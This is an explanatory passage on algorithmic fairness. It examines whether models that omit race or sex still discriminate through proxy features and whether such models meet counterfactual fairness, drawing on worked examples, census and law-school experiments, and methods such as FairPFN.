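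Yang and Dobbie tested two related remedies on data from New York City's pretrial system. One estimates the model with race included, then assigns everyone the same average value of race. The other estimates the model on white defendants and applies it to everyone. In the worked example, the coefficient on output would be 1 under either approach. Yang and Dobbie found that both would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

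### Predicting the attribute and testing the model

An auditor who has $A$ for some people can train a classifier to predict it from $X$. Ceccon and colleagues measure proxy strength by that classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the classifier uses all the features together, it can find combinations that checking one column at a time would miss.

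A high AUC for predicting $A$ from $X$ shows that a model could use the information about $A$, but the auditor has to examine the model itself to learn whether it does. If the supervisors in the worked example had given no bonus, output would predict sex just as well, but dropping the sex column would leave the coefficient on output at 1. A model that approves everyone doesn't use the information either.

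One way to check whether the other features carry $A$ is to put $A$ back, refit the model and see whether their coefficients change. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, explains why this can mislead. Suppose that two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are interchangeable. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives each a coefficient of 0.5 when both are in the model, and gives either one a coefficient of 1 when the other is left out. An auditor will therefore call whichever feature they start with a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, which can set coefficients to zero, may discard either. Comparing the predictions $\mu(x)$ and $h(x)$ avoids this confusion between ordinary features, but it too becomes unstable if $A$ is almost interchangeable with one of them.

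Other researchers examine how the model produces its output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) argues that a gap between groups does not establish its cause, which matters both for legal arguments and for choosing a repair. For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for a component that correlates closely with the protected attribute and also influences the output, which rules out features that the model ignores. But correlation ignores scale, so $1.2X$ is exactly as correlated with $A$ as $X$ is, and the search can't distinguish a justified coefficient from an inflated one. Only comparison with an aware model reveals the extra 0.2.

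### An experiment on census records

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the remaining features predicted the removed attribute and how models trained without it behaved. The main dataset was Adult, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

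With sex and marital status removed, the best classifier still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.94. After age, race and every feature whose correlation with a sensitive attribute exceeded 0.35 were also removed, six features remained: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Classifiers using these six still predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.79 to 0.80. They were right about 75% of the time, while always guessing "male" would be right 68% of the time, the share of men in the data.

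The additional deletions reduced the XGBoost income model's accuracy from 87.0% to 83.8%. Predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be about 75% accurate, so the model lost roughly a quarter of its improvement over that rule.

The benefit is less clear, because the difference in true positive rates between men and women shrank for four of the seven ordinary models and grew for the other three. For XGBoost it fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percentage points, while for the random forest it rose from 2.2 to 7.0. The test set contained only about 160 high-earning women, so changes of this size could easily be chance. Both versions of each model already excluded sex, so the comparison measures only the effect of deleting the extra columns.

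Cornacchia and colleagues tested whether the models relied on proxies. For each person whom a model predicted to have a low income, they generated up to 100 altered records that the same model would classify as high-income. They then gave these records to the classifier that predicts sex and measured the percentage for which its prediction changed, which they call "Counterfactual Flips". Unlike the ordinary flip test, this procedure changes the features and infers sex from them. For the seven ordinary models on Adult, the percentage was 67 to 79 points higher for women than for men.

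Cornacchia and colleagues interpret this as evidence of discrimination, since women's records had to acquire male characteristics to get a favourable prediction. But the measure can be high even for a model that has learned no bias from the labels. In the worked example without the supervisors' bonus, if $U$ is normally distributed and the cut-off for promotion is an output of 1, the best guess is that anyone with an output above 0.5 is a man. Every altered record that passes the cut-off is therefore classified as male, so the inferred sex changes for rejected women but not for rejected men whom the classifier had already identified as men.

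A small difference on this measure also did not guarantee similar error rates. A model trained to hide sex from a second network had a difference of only 8 points under one method of generating records, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 14 percentage points, more than those of any ordinary model.

### Values that reveal a group

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), which examines the Adult data one value at a time, helps explain the AUC of 0.94. Cornacchia and colleagues list only sex and marital status as removed from the fuller version, so the "relationship" column presumably remained. Sharma found that, after rounding, 100% of the 19,716 people recorded as "Husband" were men, and 99.9% of the 2,331 recorded as "Wife" were women. Those two values cover nearly half the dataset.

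Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. The proposed test divides a feature into values or ranges and finds the one with the highest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold $T$, which depends on the group's share of the whole population, $\pi$, and a chosen strength of evidence, $B$:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

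$B$ is a Bayes factor, which is how much seeing the value multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the group. Sharma mostly uses $B=19$, which would raise an even chance to 95%. A fixed threshold of 95% probability would be much harder to reach for small groups. A value would have to multiply the odds by about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of the population, compared with 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%.

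The main argument for the test is that common measures of association average over everybody and so miss rare values. Mutual information, for example, measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the group. The table shows some of Sharma's results. The Bayes factors use a cautious lower estimate of each share.

| Value in the Adult data | Group | People with the value | Share in the group | Mutual information | Bayes factor |
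|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Men | 19,716 | 100.0% | 0.225 | 2,502 |
| Married to a civilian | Men | 22,379 | 88.9% | 0.101 | 3.8 |
| Wife | Women | 2,331 | 99.9% | 0.055 | 667 |
| Private household service | Women | 242 | 94.2% | 0.004 | 21 |
| Born in the United States | Asian or Pacific Islander | 43,832 | 1.0% | 0.035 | 0.28 |
| Born in China | Asian or Pacific Islander | 122 | 97.5% | 0.008 | 519 |

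Being born in the United States has higher mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander identity than being born in China does, because US birth makes that identity a little less likely for a very large number of people. A lender that screened for high mutual information would flag US birth and might miss birth in China, even though being born there almost identifies someone as a member of the group.

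The better measure depends on the purpose. An average such as $R^2$ is the relevant one for explaining the overall gap between men and women. The 242 private household workers make up about 0.5% of the data, so a model could treat them badly without much effect on that gap. Sharma's test suits a lender who wants to know whether any column lets a model single out members of a group, however few they are.

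Like every test that scores one feature at a time, this one can miss features that are weak proxies individually but strong ones together. Visiting one of the 21 websites in the earlier example raises the odds that the visitor is a woman by a factor of 1.5, far below any threshold Sharma uses, but together the websites identify sex correctly 83% of the time. Sharma acknowledges this limit and recommends also checking for gaps in outcomes. The test also doesn't use the model, so it can flag a feature that has no effect on any decision.

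### Deleting proxies or adjusting them

Lenders usually delete a column once they decide it is a proxy. Sharma measured the resulting loss in predictive performance on 2018 California census data, again predicting whether income exceeds $50,000. With a weaker evidence threshold of $B=3$, the test flagged educational attainment as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", because that group was over-represented among people without a high-school diploma. Deleting the column reduced the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

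Sharma instead proposes keeping the column but adding a correction to each person's value. A separate model calculates the correction from the other features. The model is trained to reduce the highest concentration of group members in any range of the adjusted column while keeping the corrections small. Training requires data on people's race, but the lender doesn't need it to score a new applicant.

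A neural network adjuster preserved between 51% and 89% of the AUC that deletion would have lost, across three correction strengths. At the middle strength, the highest share of group members in any range fell from 29% to 16%, close to the 11% that remained after deletion, and the model kept 77% of the column's benefit. Adding enough random noise to lower the share to only 20% eliminated that benefit entirely.

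These savings are proportions of about one hundredth of the AUC scale, which runs from 0.5 to 1, so neither choice affects this model much. The income model receives the adjusted column along with the other features the adjuster used to calculate the correction, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn that correction, subtract it and recover the original column. The adjusted column reveals less about race on its own, but the full set of features contains exactly as much information about race as before. Deletion reduces accuracy more, but it removes whatever information was unique to the column.

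## Is an unaware model counterfactually fair in the causal sense?

An unaware model is usually not counterfactually fair in the causal sense. It doesn't use the sensitive attribute directly, but its predictions still depend on things the attribute has affected, such as a person's income or exam scores. Counterfactual fairness rules out this indirect dependence, which a flip test doesn't detect.

### The definition and its three steps

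Counterfactual fairness requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved background factors, $U$. For example, one equation might compute an applicant's exam score from her sex, her school and a background factor such as ability. Any variable that $A$ influences, directly or through other variables, is called a descendant of $A$.

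Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and attribute $a$, every prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that the model would make if the equations set $A$ to $a'$. Both sides condition on the same recorded $x$ and $a$ because they concern the same person. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps:

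1. Infer the person's background factors $U$ from the recorded $x$ and $a$ ("abduction").
2. Replace the equation for $A$ with the new value $a'$ ("action").
3. Recompute every descendant of $A$ from the same background factors, and run the model on the new record ("prediction").

If the record determines $U$ exactly, the three steps yield a single alternative set of features, $x_{a'}$, and the requirement becomes $f(x,a) = f(x_{a'},a')$. A flip test compares $f(x,a)$ with $f(x,a')$. It keeps the original features $x$, so there is no need to infer $U$.

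*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a female university applicant whose entrance exam score might have been different if she were male, because a man might have faced different educational barriers. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that ignoring such connections reduces the causal question to changing only the attribute.

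### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

To put numbers on this, let race $A$ be a fair coin, and let aggressiveness $U$ have mean 0 and variance 1 and be independent of $A$. A driver's taste for red cars is $X = A + U$, and the accident measure is $Y = U + \text{noise}$. The aware regression gives $X - A$, which equals $U$. The unaware regression gives $0.8X - 0.4$. (The slope follows from the omitted-variable formula with $b=1$ and $g=-1$.)

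A driver with $A=1$ and $X=1.5$ has $U=0.5$, by the equation for $X$. With $U$ held fixed, setting $A$ to 0 gives $X=0.5$. The aware model predicts $1.5-1=0.5$ for the real driver and $0.5-0=0.5$ for the counterfactual one, so race makes no difference. The unaware model's prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.

A flip test would leave $X$ at 1.5. The aware prediction then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while the unaware prediction stays at 0.8. But anyone with $A=0$ and $X=1.5$ has $U=1.5$, so the flipped record describes a different and much more aggressive driver, and the aware model is right to predict a higher risk. Kusner and colleagues warn in their supplement that comparing people who share $X$ but differ in $A$ means comparing people with different background factors.

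The table adds the averaged model, with equal weights for both races. Extra squared error has the same meaning as in the hiring example.

| Model | Change when only $A$ switches | Change when $A$'s effects change too | Gap between groups | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware: $X - A$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unaware: $0.8X - 0.4$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Averaged: $X - 0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

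The flip test ranks the aware and unaware models in the wrong order. The aware model fails it, although it is counterfactually fair and more accurate. It uses race to estimate how much of a driver's taste for red cars reflects aggression. Without race, the regression treats every taste for red as partial evidence of aggression, so it overcharges the race that likes red cars. Averaging removed the supervisors' whole bonus in the hiring example, but it does worst here because it drops the correction for race.

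An aware model is not always fair, however. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts graduates' success in a world where discrimination affects that success directly. In the notation above, $Y = U + \eta A + \text{noise}$. The aware regression recovers $U + \eta A$, so when $A$ and its effects change, its prediction changes by $\eta$, while the unaware regression's prediction changes by $0.8 + 0.2\eta$. The unaware model is closer to counterfactual fairness when $\eta$ exceeds 1. In the example with biased supervisors, $\eta = 2$, so the prediction changes by 2 for the aware model and 1.2 for the unaware one. (The supplement prints a slightly wrong coefficient on $U$ for the aware regression in this case, but its conclusion holds.)

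Kusner and colleagues reach zero in such cases by predicting from $U$ itself. Their algorithm infers the background factors for everyone in the training data, fits a predictor to those factors and any non-descendants of $A$, then infers the factors for each new applicant. For the supervisors' ratings, it would predict $U + 1$, or $X - A + 1$. This prediction has an extra squared error of 1 against the biased ratings, and computing it requires the applicant's sex. Silva (2024), a member of the team, recalls in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that they worded the definition partly to show that unawareness was "a silly concept" and that conditioning on $A$ matters.

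### When an unaware model passes

Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the simplest condition: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of $A$.

The proof follows the three steps. Let $W$ be a non-descendant of $A$. Tracing the equation for $W$ back through all its causes never leads to $A$, so $W = w(U)$ for some function $w$. Both sides of the definition use the same distribution of $U$, inferred from the same record. Setting $A$ to a new value replaces only the equation for $A$, which plays no part in $w$. Therefore

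$$W_{a} = w(U) = W_{a'}$$

and any prediction $g(W)$ has the same distribution on both sides.

To meet this condition, the analyst must delete everything downstream of $A$ as well as the column for $A$ itself. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) requires that no chain of arrows lead from $A$ to an input in the causal graph, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Checking this takes only a rough causal ordering of the variables and no equations, so Kusner and colleagues call it Level 1, the weakest of their three levels of assumptions. They warn that in many problems few features, if any, qualify. None did in their law school data. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025), which applies Level 1 to student data, reports that removing an attribute and its causal influence can drastically reduce performance.

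Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, thought features suitable for Level 1 were so rare that they implemented "Level 1" with every feature except $A$. That is an unaware model, so its results are not evidence about Level 1. Silva calls Level 1 and unawareness diametrically opposed.

A feature can correlate with $A$ and still satisfy the lemma, as long as $A$ does not cause it. A mother's race influences her child's race and not the reverse, so a model may use the mother's race even when the child's race is the sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues say that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should add the mother's race to the sensitive attributes.

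An unaware model can also pass if it uses descendants of $A$ whose effects cancel. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) adds a second feature to the red car example, $X_2 = A$, a perfect proxy for race. A model that predicts $X - X_2$ never receives $A$ itself, yet its output is exactly $U$. Ordinary regression would learn this model because it is the most accurate one, and an analyst who then deleted the proxy would make the model unfair again. An imperfect proxy reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. If $X_2$ is race plus independent noise with variance 0.25, the regression's prediction changes by about 0.44 when $A$ and its effects change, compared with 0.8 without the proxy.

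Exact cancellation depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts the supervisors' ratings, a perfect proxy for sex would let the unaware model reproduce the whole bias. Kusner and colleagues think cancellation will not happen in general.

Finally, the causal links may be so weak that the prediction hardly changes. The unaware law school model looked nearly fair with respect to sex because sex had very little influence on grades and test scores in the causal model that Kusner and colleagues fitted. Such a model still violates the exact definition, which requires no change.

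### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

For every model in the red car table, the causal change equals the gap between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are "basically" equivalent in general. If they were right, an auditor could compare the groups' average predictions without using a causal model.

The argument that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that the background factors are independent of $A$. A counterfactually fair prediction has the same distribution whichever value $A$ takes. If the prediction depends only on background factors, and those factors have the same distribution in both groups, then the predictions do too, which is demographic parity. Silva accepts this implication for predictors built only from such factors. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it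 for a model of university admissions in which sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables.

The implication fails when a model uses non-descendants that correlate with $A$, such as the mother's race. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure for equalized odds in photographs. They used an image generator to change sex characteristics such as facial hair and jawlines in pictures of celebrities, and human annotators discarded poor edits, leaving 230 images. They then trained a classifier for blond hair to give the same answer before and after an edit. The share of predictions that changed after an edit fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the equalized odds gap on the original test photographs rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

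Jung and colleagues blame features such as hair length, which correlate with sex characteristics without being an effect of them. Whether hair length is an effect of $A$ depends on what $A$ means. A physical trait such as a beard does not change hair length, but social expectations about women and men surely affect how they wear their hair. If $A$ means sex in a wider sense that includes those expectations, hair length is a descendant of $A$, the edited photographs are not true counterfactuals, and the classifier may not be counterfactually fair.

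The claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness is much weaker. Dutta and colleagues give a counterexample in which an advertiser shows expensive housing to white people with high incomes and Black people with low incomes. If half of each race has a high income, half of each race sees the advert, which satisfies demographic parity. But if race does not affect income, changing any person's race would change whether they see the advert.

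Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem avoids such cases by letting the analyst choose the causal model. Given a predictor that satisfies demographic parity, the analyst defines the prediction itself as the background factor. In the housing example, "sees the advert" would become a trait that race does not influence, so switching race could not change it. Silva rightly objects that this treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. If the analyst can invent the causal model, the theorem cannot show what would have happened to anyone had their race been different.

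Silva's own counterexample closely fits the red car example. Suppose each driver has two levels of aggressiveness, $U_0$ and $U_1$, one for each race the driver could have been, so that changing race would make some drivers calmer and others more aggressive. Each level has mean 0 and variance 1. The insurer sees only the level for the driver's actual race, so its data look the same as before, and $X - A$ still satisfies demographic parity. But changing a driver's race now changes the prediction by $U_1 - U_0$. If the two levels are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the average size of this change is 0.8. The aware model is counterfactually fair only if the two levels are identical for every driver, an assumption implicit in $X = A + U$.

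*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nonetheless cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having shown the supposed equivalence, and uses it to dismiss counterfactual fairness as a way of detecting proxy discrimination.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a narrower equivalence holds for students whose coursework depends on their gender, ability and luck. In that case, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, meaning that among equally able students, the predictions must have the same distribution for each gender. This implies overall parity, but overall parity isn't enough for counterfactual fairness. In the housing example, with income in place of ability, at each income level one race always sees the advert and the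 other never does.

Their version redraws luck when it computes the counterfactual, so a noisy neighbour who spoiled a student's homework in reality may not spoil it in the counterfactual. It also assumes that ability is a known, deterministic function of a student's gender and coursework. An auditor who uses their result therefore still needs a causal account of what produced the coursework.

Demographic parity isn't always the relevant measure either. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group measure matches counterfactual fairness in three situations:

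- If race affects which crimes police report but not who commits them, the match is demographic parity.
- If lab results exist only for people who had a test, and both illness and social status make a test more likely, it is equalized odds.
- If a bank's records cover only people who chose that bank because of their finances and their group, it is calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same rate of good outcomes in each group.

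These results assume that $A$ and $Y$ are related only through such distortions, that $A$ has no hidden common causes with the other variables, and that no effects cancel exactly. An auditor who accepts these assumptions can test counterfactual fairness with ordinary group data, but must first identify which situation applies. The three measures generally conflict, so an auditor who gets this wrong could fail a fair model.

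### Equations that nobody can fully test

Critics object that judgments of counterfactual fairness depend on causal models that no data can confirm. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data come from experiments on every variable. For example, no experiment could distinguish the two versions of the red car world, because nobody can observe the same driver as a member of both races.

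They reply that analysts should treat a causal model as a conjecture, test its implications, and revise it when new measurements contradict it. They also mention a method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once. Silva recommends partial identification, which calculates the range of answers compatible with the data instead of a single answer. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls for more simulations of how wrong assumptions distort fairness estimates.

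If the definition covered only average effects, which experiments can measure, it would avoid the problem but protect people less. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could discriminate strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half while having an average effect of zero.

The objection weakens a claim that a model is fair much more than a claim that it is unfair. In the red car world, the unaware model's prediction changes by $0.8(1 + U_1 - U_0)$ when a driver's race changes. This change averages 0.8 whatever the correlation between $U_0$ and $U_1$, so at least some drivers' predictions must change. That conclusion requires only that race has no hidden common causes with the other variables. Calling the aware model fair requires the untestable assumption that $U_0$ and $U_1$ are equal for each driver.

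### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Some philosophers and social scientists reject the question. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects. Asking what would have happened had she not been Latina requires an account of what being Latina is. If race were a biological trait, one could imagine changing that trait alone, but they consider this view scientifically outdated. Sceptics about race deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and power create racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that such a category can vary independently of that history and power.

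Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a related argument against modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one part of a causal model without changing how the others work. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, they argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On their view, drawing a causal arrow from "sex" to the way others treat women is a mistake, like saying that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried.

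Even people who accept the question may disagree about what it means. Anthis and Veitch ask what the White counterpart of Bob, a Black defendant, would be like. He might have White parents, or White grandparents as well, and his family might or might not live in the same majority-Black neighbourhood. Each choice gives Bob a different counterfactual record, and Anthis and Veitch don't say which is right.

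Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be feasible even though making all of them together is not. They cite experiments that change how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what perceived race is. Silva thinks the critics infer too much, because some aspects of race may still be causes even if no single intervention covers all of them.

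The name experiments are good evidence that perceived race affects employers, but they resemble a flip test because they change the name and leave the applicant's schooling and career unchanged. An unaware model fails counterfactual fairness because race influences things like schooling, and evidence of that influence has to come from elsewhere, such as research on how segregated housing affected schools. Such research can show that the features reflect the effects of discrimination without determining who White Bob would have been, but it can't provide the individual comparison that the definition requires.

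Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep a person's group (such as race) and all the equations fixed and ask what different background conditions would have led to a different outcome. In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group and anyone else whose qualifications exceed a threshold. With group held fixed, qualifications affect the outcome only for minority applicants.

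This exposes the employer's direct use of group membership, which a flip test would also detect. If the employer stopped using group membership and required the qualifications from everyone, the difference in that example would disappear. Bynum and colleagues say in a footnote that one would then have to ask whether the qualifications measure only what is morally relevant or also people's access to resources. Counterfactual fairness is meant to answer that question by tracing the effects of $A$ on the features.

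### Effects that may be legitimate

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form treats every effect of $A$ as unfair, which can be too strict. Kusner and colleagues discuss a simplified version of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1970s. Women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied more often to courses that rejected most applicants. Someone who thinks the women chose those courses freely may not regard the lower rate as discrimination. Under the basic definition, a predictor of admission still could not use the course without adjustment, because sex influences it.

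Path-specific fairness lets the analyst decide which causal paths from $A$ are unfair. Write $x_F$ for the features that the analyst accepts as they are, and $x_R$ for those on an unfair path. Where the record determines the background factors exactly, the requirement becomes

$$f(x_F, x_R, a) = f(x_F, x_{R,a'}, a')$$

where $x_{R,a'}$ contains the recomputed values of $x_R$. The accepted features keep their recorded values on both sides.

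If the analyst accepts no effects of $A$, the requirement is the basic definition of counterfactual fairness. If the analyst accepts all the features, none are recomputed and the requirement becomes $f(x,a) = f(x,a')$, which a flip test checks. Every unaware model then passes. An employer who defends an unaware model by citing its flip rate of zero is therefore assuming that all the attribute's effects on the model's inputs are acceptable.

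People can argue about that assumption one feature at a time. For example, women might have chosen their courses freely, or schools might have steered them away from the subjects with more places. Dutta and colleagues propose that the analyst name the "critical" features a job requires, such as weightlifting ability for firefighters, and measure only the bias those features cannot explain. They add that a purely causal method, which follows paths, can excuse too much bias. When two features reveal $A$ jointly but not separately, such a method may attribute the resulting bias entirely to the critical one, whereas their measure still counts it. But their measure is zero by design if the employer labels every feature critical.

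Silva raises a different worry, that the ignored effects of $A$ may continue after the decision. If customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, the owner is more likely to default, and a counterfactually fair score doesn't change that. Silva suggests using ordinary predictions to screen out extreme risks, ranking the remaining applicants by the fair score, and having governments or charities share the cost of failures. Without such support, the borrower and the bank would bear the losses caused by the customers' prejudice.

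## What do tests find when the other features change too?

An unaware model's prediction changes only if its remaining inputs change. To test such a model for indirect effects, researchers therefore have to decide how a person's grades, job or marital status would differ if their race or sex were different. Some derive this from an assumed causal graph, while others try to learn it from data.

### The law school experiment

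Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict each student's average first-year grade from race, sex, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. In their causal graph, race, sex and a hidden variable for the student's knowledge all affect the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade.

"Counterfactual Fairness" compared four models. The full model used every input, and the unaware model left out race and sex. Fair K inferred each student's knowledge, a hidden variable, and predicted from that alone. Fair Add, which had no hidden variable, estimated GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, then predicted only from the differences between the student's actual results and those estimates.

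On students held back for testing, the root mean squared error was 0.873 for the full model, 0.894 for the unaware model, 0.929 for Fair K and 0.918 for Fair Add. Even the full model was not very accurate, so these small differences matter more than they seem to. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) reports a similar comparison on 20,412 law students. Predicting the same grade for everyone gave an error of 0.952, compared with 0.896 for a model with every input. The unaware model achieved about three quarters of that improvement, and a fair model based on inferred knowledge achieved about a third.

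To test for counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed their causal graph was correct and fitted its equations to the data. They then generated students' results with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex, and plotted the predictions for both versions. If a model is counterfactually fair, the two curves coincide.

Switching students' race between white and Black, Asian or Mexican separated the full model's curves and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Switching their sex barely moved either model's curves.

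In the assumed graph, changing a student's race changes their GPA and LSAT score. The unaware model uses both as inputs without adjusting for race, so its predictions change too. The full model also receives the changed race, so its predictions change more. Because Kusner and colleagues assumed that race affects both inputs, the unaware model was almost bound to fail, and the experiment mainly showed how much its predictions changed.

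Sex had little influence on grades and test scores in the fitted graph. Its effects on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its effect on the LSAT was 1.1 for both. Kusner and colleagues give the same explanation for the full model, but the explanation is incomplete in that case because the full model also received sex directly and must have given it little weight.

Ma and colleagues measured the shift in predictions under changes of race with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far predictions must move on average for one distribution to match another. The distance was 65.7 with the full model and 10.1 with the unaware one for the law students, and 5.2 and 2.0 on the Adult income data. The units are unclear, since predicted grades differ by far less than 65 points, but the ratios suggest that leaving out race removed about 85% of the shift in the first dataset and 62% in the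 second.

Removing the rest reduced accuracy on the Adult data from 80.9% for the unaware model to 74.5% for a fair model built from the assumed graph. That is no better than giving everyone the same prediction.

### FairPFN

Robertson and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming a graph for every new dataset. Their model, FairPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it takes a whole table as its input. They trained it on simulated data for which they knew the fair answer:

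1. Build a random neural network with few connections, and treat it as a set of structural equations in which $A$ is binary and has no causes.
2. Run the network to generate a biased dataset with $A$, other features and a yes-or-no outcome.
3. Cut every connection leading out of $A$ and run it again to get each person's fair outcome.
4. Show the transformer the biased data and train it to predict the fair outcomes.

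FairPFN was trained on data from about 1.5 million sets of equations, which took about three days on one graphics card. To apply it to a real dataset, a user only has to supply the table and say which column is $A$. FairPFN is therefore an aware model, trained to remove the effects of $A$ from its predictions.

Robertson and colleagues evaluated it on six kinds of simulated data, with 100 datasets of each kind and between 100 and 10,000 records per dataset. They had written the equations that generated the data, so they could compute each person's true counterfactual record. They used these records in a reference method called the counterfactual average. It averages an aware model's predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records, so both versions of the person get the same prediction.

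Their "Unaware" baseline, as explained earlier, averages the aware model's predictions over both values of $A$. If $f$ is the aware model, the baseline's prediction minus the counterfactual average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x,a') - f(x_{a'},a')\big]$$

This is half the change from the other features. The aware model differs from the counterfactual average by half the total change, $\tfrac{1}{2}[f(x,a)-f(x_{a'},a')]$. The table gives the standard deviation of each method's difference from that average, in units of probability.

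| Kind of data | Aware | Averaged over $A$ ("Unaware") | FairPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Direct-Effect | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Indirect-Effect | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fair Observable | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Fair Unobservable | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fair Additive Noise | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the Direct-Effect data, $A$ influences the outcome but not the other features. Flipping $A$ in a record therefore gives the true counterfactual record, so the baseline matches the counterfactual average by construction. Robertson and colleagues call this baseline the optimal strategy in this case.

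When $A$ acts through other features, averaging removes only part of its effect on the prediction. In the Indirect-Effect data, the remaining error had a standard deviation of 0.08, so the change in the other features typically moved the aware model's prediction by about 0.16. FairPFN came closer to the counterfactual average than averaging did in four of the six kinds of data.

Robertson and colleagues also measured the average causal effect of $A$ on the predictions. Among four methods without causal information, FairPFN ranked 1.88 on average and was beaten only by the averaging baseline, on the Direct-Effect data. On 40% of the 600 datasets, no other method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN.

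These simulations suit FairPFN because they share the assumptions behind its training data. When Robertson and colleagues added a cause of $A$ to the simulation, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. It also did not remove the effects of any second sensitive attribute, sometimes overcorrected when the effect of $A$ was very strong, and was erratic on datasets with fewer than 250 records.

The tests of FairPFN on real data used the law school survey and Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute. FairPFN doesn't use a causal graph, but evaluating its results required assuming one for each dataset. The law school graph adds arrows from GPA to the LSAT score and from the LSAT score to the first-year grade. In both datasets, race had an average effect of less than 0.01 on FairPFN's predictions, and FairPFN's accuracy was close to the aware model's.

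The averaging baseline also did fairly well. On the law school data, the mean difference from the counterfactual average was 0.09 for the aware model, 0.03 for the baseline and 0.01 for FairPFN. On Adult, the differences were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. The baseline's difference was therefore roughly a third of the aware model's on the law school data and two fifths on Adult, where it matched FairPFN's.

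The results for individuals are less clear. Robertson and colleagues say that changing race altered no one's FairPFN prediction by more than 0.05 in the law school data or 0.2 in Adult. But a caption in their appendix gives a maximum of 0.75 for Adult, with a mean of 0.01. If the caption is right, at least one person's predicted chance of a high income depended heavily on race. The 0.2 figure may leave out outliers.

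They also tested exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a model under a group fairness constraint. The model's predictions changed about as much between actual and counterfactual records as random guesses did.

The baseline's results don't apply exactly to models that drop $A$. Averaging did better than dropping $A$ on the simulated data and in the hiring example, but slightly worse on Adult and worse in the red car example.

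### Tests that need no causal graph

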